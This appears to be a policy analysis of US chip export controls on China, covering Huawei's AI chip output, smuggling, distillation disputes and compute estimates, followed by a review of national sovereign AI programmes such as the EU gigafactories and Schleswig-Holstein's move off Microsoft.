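After American rules stopped TSMC from making Huawei's processors in September 2020, Huawei used up its stockpile. In 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made in China. According to CEPA, Beijing pointed to Huawei's new phones as early evidence that China was overcoming the controls through innovation, while American officials saw them as evidence that the controls were working. The processor was a real achievement for SMIC, but it came five years after TSMC began making 7-nanometre chips.

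Huawei's AI chips relied on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. China also stockpiled around 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on it took effect. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, contained TSMC processors and Korean memory.

Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Its median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year:

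- 750,000 with a slower type of memory, probably from the Chinese firm CXMT;
- 430,000 with foreign HBM that reached China in earlier years;
- 240,000 with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM.

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. To compare different chips, analysts count *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s needed to do the same number of calculations per second. Huawei's 2026 chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei would reach 6% of Nvidia's output.

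Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 at low-precision arithmetic. The gap per dollar is smaller. If the 950DT version costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as a B300 at $40,000. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate its answer, so a Chinese company loses less by running a finished model on Huawei's chips than by training one on them.

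Lithography is the main limit on quality. Without EUV machines, SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei could compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect:

share of working pieces = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

If 70% of phone processors measuring 137 mm² work, then by the formula 18% of the 665 mm² pieces of silicon in the 910C would work, and 35% of the 400 mm² pieces in the 950. SMIC's real defect rate is not public, but Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the pieces smaller so that a larger share would work.

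High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on how many AI chips China can make. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon have enough capacity for millions of Ascend processors, but Chinese HBM production had barely begun. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, but this counts only chips with Chinese HBM and so leaves out the type that makes up half of Huawei's 2026 production. With optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia makes in 2026.

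### Who closed the Chinese market?

TrendForce projects that Chinese designers' share of China's AI chip market will rise to 50% in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. This growth fits Huang's warning, but Beijing caused some of it.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those sales were about 2% of its data-centre revenue, which was $107.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing was holding up large imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import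 approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips would equal roughly two-thirds of Huawei's output for the whole year. However, the figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The first licensed shipments made up under 1% of the previous quarter's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). Nvidia had therefore reported at most $3.3 billion of licensed sales in the two quarters. That is at most $5,500 per chip, when the chips normally cost tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may not yet have counted many of them as sold. But even a much smaller stockpile would mean that Beijing itself was now keeping some compute out of China.

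Huang's supporters can answer that Beijing could refuse the H200 only because the controls had already pushed customers towards Huawei. Without the controls, Beijing might still have turned Nvidia away, but probably later.

### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that Chinese companies had acquired or could rent by about the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
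|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

If nearly all the rented chips were American designs, those designs supplied about two-thirds of the total. By this count, China was far from independent three years after the first broad controls. Rented chips were the largest source, and the November 2026 rule on remote access now limits them. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs because of long-distance delays, but those delays would matter only if a company split one run between countries.

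A second ChinaTalk estimate, calculated from the computing power that Chinese models need, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because changing the assumed share of chips in use by one percentage point moves the second estimate by about 186,000.

The scale of smuggling is nearly as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines one estimate from court cases and press reports of missing chips with another from the number and size of sellers in China's grey market. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found, which could be from 10% to 80%. Customs records also point to smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia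 in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Estimates of China's share of world compute differ mainly in whether they count smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Smuggled chips add about 3 percentage points, and rented chips add about 5 more by ChinaTalk's estimate. The share without smuggled or rented chips had been falling, as supporters of export controls would expect.

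### Chinese models and the American lead

DeepSeek runs its V4 model on Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Training on Huawei's Ascend chips is harder. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on them with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Clusters of that size exist. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

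The gap between models has been much smaller than the gap in chips. In Stanford's index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024, 1.7% in February 2025 and 2.7% in March 2026. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, had already called hardware controls futile after Tencent built a large model with the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was then legal in China.

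Supporters of export controls can reply that strict controls are newer than they seem. Until October 2023, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s. Leaderboards also measure the quality of a model's answers, not how many customers its developer can serve or how many experiments it can run. On the harder cyber tests in July 2026, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models.

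### Copying a stronger model's answers

*Distillation* means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers and reasoning, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar text. This saves much of the trial and error that went into building the stronger model.

In January 2025, DeepSeek measured the benefit of training one model on another's output. It trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own R1 model, and the resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same Alibaba model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error.

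American companies say Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter export controls, and outsiders cannot easily check its figures. DeepSeek had earlier denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained some.

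The dispute is mostly about how much such copying contributes. If each of those exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. Copying on that scale could not replace the main stage of training or the chips it requires. But it could noticeably improve a model's reasoning and coding, because it yielded 20 times as many examples as DeepSeek used in its own experiment.

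Distillation helps labs catch up with the best existing models more than it helps them move ahead. DeepSeek itself concluded that surpassing those models would still take stronger base models and more large-scale training. Distillation may therefore help explain why Chinese models are only months behind even though Chinese labs have so little compute. That would support McGuire's case for restricting models as well as chips.

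### What economists have measured

Economists try to isolate the effect of export controls with a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes at firms affected by a rule with changes at similar firms that were not. If patents rise by 60% in the first group and 20% in the second over the same years, economists attribute the extra 40 percentage points to the rule.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, studied a 2007 American rule on civilian goods with military uses, comparing products the rule covered with those it narrowly left out. Affected Chinese firms sharply reduced their imports of the covered products, spent 49% more on research, filed 41% more patents and had 30% more active inventors. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, by Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), used data on publicly traded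 Chinese companies from 2017 to 2022 and also found more patents and research spending at companies on the US Entity List.

These results support Huang's side, but a firm that files 41% more patents may still be unable to make HBM. Losing foreign partners also does damage. Chinese firms that worked less with American inventors after being sanctioned produced fewer and weaker patents.

Export controls also hurt American suppliers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that American suppliers stopped selling to restricted Chinese customers, as Washington intended, but struggled to find new ones. They lost $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank lending fell. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in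 the United States and allied countries. It found no substantial evidence that the controls harmed innovation, though rising demand for AI chips could have hidden a modest loss.

China also turned to other suppliers. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly trade data and finds that American measures reduced American chip exports, while the EU, Japan and Singapore exported more chipmaking equipment. Allied firms therefore gained business while helping China equip its own factories. American companies also brought fewer inventions to China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12 to 40% in restricted fields, relative to other fields.

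### Rare earths and Nexperia

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and factory machines. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Some car factories abroad soon had to stop work. Washington restricted exports of chip design software to China in May, then lifted the restriction in July as part of a deal that also covered rare earths.

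In October China went further and claimed the right to require licenses for some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, much as the United States does for foreign chips that use American technology. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met three weeks later, China suspended the October rules for a year but kept those from April. The United States cut tariffs and suspended a recent rule that had extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List.

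One such company was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. On 30 September 2025, a day after the American ownership rule came out, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions, saying it feared that know-how and production would leave Europe. A Dutch court also suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. Beijing then blocked exports from China, where Nexperia packaged about 70% of its chips, and Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico. In November China allowed exports for civilian use and the Dutch government suspended its order, but the court kept the chief executive suspended.

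Nexperia's parts often cost only a few cents, so a country does not need the most advanced technology to have leverage. In both disputes, Beijing won relief from newer measures but did not get the main controls on advanced chips removed. Trump agreed to H200 sales after the summit, but Huang had lobbied for them for months, as AsiaOne notes, so it is hard to tell whether rare earths were the deciding factor.

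China's restrictions also push customers away. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in the American rare-earth company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price.

### China without controls

Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first broad rule of October 2022, so Chinese companies would have spent far more on AI in the following years anyway. Comparing firms covered by the rules with firms that were not does not solve this problem, because the second group may have changed too, for example if Beijing responded by subsidising the whole chip industry.

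As a rough guess, the controls have left China with about 55% less AI compute at home than it would otherwise have had, or 30% less if rented chips count as a replacement. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had recently brought in 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept buying a fifth of the world's AI compute, it would have had about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's world total. It actually had about 1.8 million at home, or 2.8 million with rented chips. This guess assumes that Beijing would have let its companies keep buying American chips, which is doubtful given its conduct in 2026.

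### Results that would favour each side

| Measure | Late 2026 | Would favour withholding | Would favour spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's compute output | Under 4% of Nvidia's | Still under 4% in 2028 | Over 10% in 2028 |
| Models trained only on Chinese chips | Meituan's claim | None within a year of the best American model | One within a few months of it |
| American lead in models | A few months | Grows to a year or more | Stays small as China uses fewer foreign chips |
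| Chinese imports of Nvidia chips | Beijing restricts them | Beijing admits them because Chinese chips fall short | Beijing refuses them and Chinese models keep up |
| Huawei's AI chip sales abroad | Few | Still few | Large sales to Nvidia's customers |

Huawei's output in 2027 will be more informative than Chinese firms' share of the domestic chip market, which Beijing can raise by blocking imports even if the country is short of chips. The stock of foreign memory should be gone by then. If Huawei's output falls, it was still relying heavily on Korean memory. If output keeps growing without more smuggling, Chinese memory makers will have filled the gap sooner than Epoch AI expects.

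## What have national AI programmes achieved?

Huawei still produces under 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia, even though Beijing can order state companies to buy Huawei's chips. Other governments have smaller home markets and less power over what companies buy. Supporters of a domestic stack think these countries can still escape dependence by building their own technology, while supporters of bargaining think fallbacks and agreements would be a better use of the money.

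### The price of staying at the frontier

The cost of training a frontier model grows about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the growth since 2016 at 2.4-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database, finds that the most expensive run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. That is roughly a doubling each year. Companies rarely publish these costs, so the true rate could be anywhere in this range.

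Frontier developers' computing budgets pay for experiments and for answering customers' requests as well as for training runs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for the whole year. A government that wanted a model only for its own ministries could avoid most of the cost of serving customers, but not the cost of experiments.

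Staff cost less than chips but are still expensive. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute, which left $2.9 billion for staff and everything else.

The largest data centres now approach one gigawatt. A site of that size costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI puts the total at $8.5 billion a year when the building cost is spread over the life of the equipment, or about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. Electricity accounts for roughly $0.6 billion of the $8.5 billion at American prices, so doubling the price of power would raise the total by only about 7%. The supply of power is a bigger problem than its price. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts would equal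 about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. But one gigawatt is only about 3% of Britain's capacity, so most large countries could support one or two such sites.

The table compares five public budgets, most of which cover several years, with OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026.

| Government | Public money | Main use | Days of OpenAI's 2026 compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
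| Japan | At least 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) by fiscal 2030 | Chip factories and AI | About 475 |
| EU and member states | 10 billion euros planned (about $12 billion) | AI gigafactories | About 88 |
| UAE | $3.54 billion | Abu Dhabi's AI cloud, and probably other digital services | 26 |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years | Subsidised compute and models | 9 |
| Portugal | Up to 200 million euros | Computing time at a gigafactory | Under 2 |

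Only Japan's plan is on a comparable scale, but it includes loans and guarantees, and much of the money goes to chip factories. Stanford HAI's *Sovereignty for Sale*, citing Reuters, reports that Japan approved another $4 billion for the chipmaker Rapidus in April 2026.

The UAE figure comes from CNAS, which lists it as the budget for a cloud with just over 4,000 Nvidia chips, or nearly $900,000 a chip. The sum equals the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi set aside for its whole digital strategy from 2025 to 2027, so most of it probably pays for other things. The figure also leaves out the UAE's planned 5-gigawatt campus, which would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt.

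### What the CNAS index counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) describes an index of 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries outside the United States and China. When CNAS launched the index in April 2026, 69% of infrastructure and model projects disclosed a foreign partner, and by the August update 63% did. Four-fifths of the projects with a disclosed foreign partner involve an American company, or about half of all infrastructure and model projects. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

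CNAS concludes that a national data centre only shifts a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. The shift still has some value, because a government that owns its chips can keep using them after a cut-off.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), the memo on how the researchers compiled the index, sets three tests. A project needs:

- a formal document, such as a law or contract, and a material public contribution;
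- an explicit national purpose, such as security, economic strength or protecting a language;
- a substantial investment, which means at least $2 million of public money for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset, where the budget is public.

The researchers rely mainly on government publications. They count a company as a partner if a project critically depends on its technology, even without a formal agreement.

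CNAS does not always seem to apply that last rule. It lists only Korean partners for South Korea's A.X K1, while noting in the same entry that SK Telecom trained the model on Nvidia chips. If it treats such projects as having no foreign partner, the 63% figure is too low, and some of the fall since April may reflect what governments disclose.

The index also gives a small dataset the same weight as a national data centre, and its spending totals mix announced money with money already spent. It records whether a project is running but not how many people use it. It excludes ordinary software purchases, so a government that replaces Microsoft Office would not appear.

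### What the national models can do

Training a model well below the frontier is affordable. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 for about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, or no more than 2.7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $8 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

CNAS finds that all the national models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Some are still good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents. The adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, and the canton can use it without sending the documents to a foreign company.

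India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. In 2025 the start-up Sarvam released a model based on one of Mistral's. In February 2026, less than two years after the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. Another project, BharatGen, presented Param2, which has 17 billion parameters. India can therefore turn subsidised compute into working models fairly quickly. It is less clear how many Indians will choose them over ChatGPT.

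The UAE had an earlier success with its Falcon models, which led a prominent ranking of open models in 2023. It trained the largest, which had 180 billion parameters, on Amazon's cloud. American and Chinese open models soon overtook Falcon, and by 2025 researchers in Abu Dhabi were building on Alibaba's Qwen. A country that wants to stay among the leaders has to keep paying for new models.

France's Mistral has gone furthest in Europe, though it is a private company and not a state programme. In September 2025 ASML invested 1.3 billion euros in a funding round that valued Mistral at 11.7 billion euros. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue had passed $400 million. Anthropic's was $65 billion by July. Mistral's models, which it trains on Nvidia chips, tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common base for national models, after Meta's Llama.

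### Europe's clouds and gigafactories

France and Germany presented Gaia-X in 2020 as a European answer to the American cloud companies. The association behind it wrote rules for sharing data and created labels that show how far a service meets European standards, but Gaia-X never ran a cloud of its own. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei all joined. The French cloud company Scaleway, a founding member, left in 2021 because it thought the project was preserving the existing imbalance in the market. Some industries use Gaia-X standards, for example in a data network for German carmakers, but the project did not oblige anyone to buy European services.

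European cloud providers' revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). But the European market grew sixfold, so their share roughly halved to 15%. The largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. Little of the fall, which was complete by 2022, can be blamed on Gaia-X, but the project has not brought a recovery. Synergy expects European firms to keep serving customers with particular local needs but gain little ground, partly because American companies invest about 10 billion euros in Europe every quarter.

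Europe has done better with supercomputers. JUPITER, in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful, and a second machine of its class is due in 2027, according to *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body. JUPITER also runs on Nvidia chips.

The much larger AI gigafactories do not exist yet. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU wants up to seven, which would cost about 30 billion euros, with private investors paying 20 billion of that. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body, lists three sites with at least 100,000 accelerators each and four with at least 75,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. If each accelerator did the work of 2.5 Nvidia H100s, as current Blackwell chips roughly do, the seven sites together would match Colossus 2 in Tennessee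 as it stands today. Newer chips would raise the total, but American sites are growing too. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach two and a half times the size of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

An informal call for interest in EU AI gigafactories drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The formal tender opened in July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived and that the Commission had extended the deadline to 3 December. The lack of bids alone means little, because bidders often wait until the last days. Two weeks later, EuroHPC JU (2026) moved the deadline for one of the tender's two lots to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to approve their share of the money.

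The European Commission wants the gigafactories running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). But winning bidders will have up to 18 months after signing a contract to start operating, so a bidder that signs in mid-2027 could start as late as the end of 2028.

### Public bodies that left Microsoft

Some governments have replaced American office software, which is much easier than replacing chips or frontier models. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source email software in October 2025. By December, nearly 80% of its office computers outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office. Most of the rest still needed Word or Excel for specialised programs.

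The state expected to save over 15 million euros in licence fees in 2026 and to spend a one-off 9 million on the remaining work. The email move caused outages and delays, courts complained, and the responsible minister apologised to staff. If 30,000 employees each lost ten hours, at 50 euros an hour, the lost time would cancel out a year's savings. The savings would still exceed the costs within a few years if such problems do not continue.

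By 2013 Munich had moved about 15,000 city computers to Linux, an open-source operating system, but in 2017 its council voted to return to Windows after complaints about compatibility. France's national gendarmerie, by contrast, has run Linux on tens of thousands of computers for well over a decade. It introduced open-source office software and browsers several years before it changed the operating system, so its staff had less to learn at once.

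The International Criminal Court's move to the German software package openDesk involves only about 1,800 workstations, according to the German newspaper Handelsblatt. The small number should make the move easier, but the court handles unusually sensitive evidence, so mistakes would have serious consequences.

### The builders' reply

Supporters of a domestic stack say that earlier programmes failed because they did not guarantee suppliers any customers. This is a fair criticism of Gaia-X, and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is partly meant to correct the problem. But the explanation does not fit France's Plan Calcul, which gave the national computer maker public orders. Private customers still stayed with IBM.

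The EU's AI gigafactories will be a better test. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU will commit in advance to buying computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. Member states must at least match this. Portugal's contribution is 200 million euros, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). The EU has committed 1 billion euros so far, which at the full 17% would support about 5.9 billion euros of equipment, or roughly two sites. Another 4 billion depends on the next EU budget.

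The operators must find the remaining customers themselves. The tender allows hyperscalers to be among the largest of these customers, and the services they run at the sites may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Public guarantees could therefore help build data centres that depend on Amazon or Microsoft for much of their income.

The builders also reply that reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. If a frontier training run costs $400 million today and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year, a government could train an equally good model two years from now for about $44 million. If frontier costs meanwhile grew 3.5-fold a year, a new frontier run would by then cost $4.9 billion. Falling costs therefore help a country that needs a good model for translation or hospital notes, but not one that wants to keep up with the best models, as it might for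 cyber defence.

### What would count as success by 2030

By 2030 the programmes should have had enough time to show results. These would be reasonable signs of success:

- European providers hold 30% of the EU cloud market, the Commission's target, without counting American services that they resell.
- Gigafactories are nearly full, and European companies and researchers use most of their capacity.
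- A model trained in a country other than the United States or China is within a year of the frontier, and customers who could choose another pay to use it.
- Designers outside the United States and China supply at least a tenth of the accelerators in new national projects.
- Hospitals, courts and ministries can run their critical services for 90 days without foreign hosted services or software updates, and have shown this in a drill.

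The third and fourth would be the hardest to achieve. Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states could train models at the leaders' pace. The last would cost far less. Even Portugal could afford the fallback they recommend, which is a stored open-weight model and local computers.
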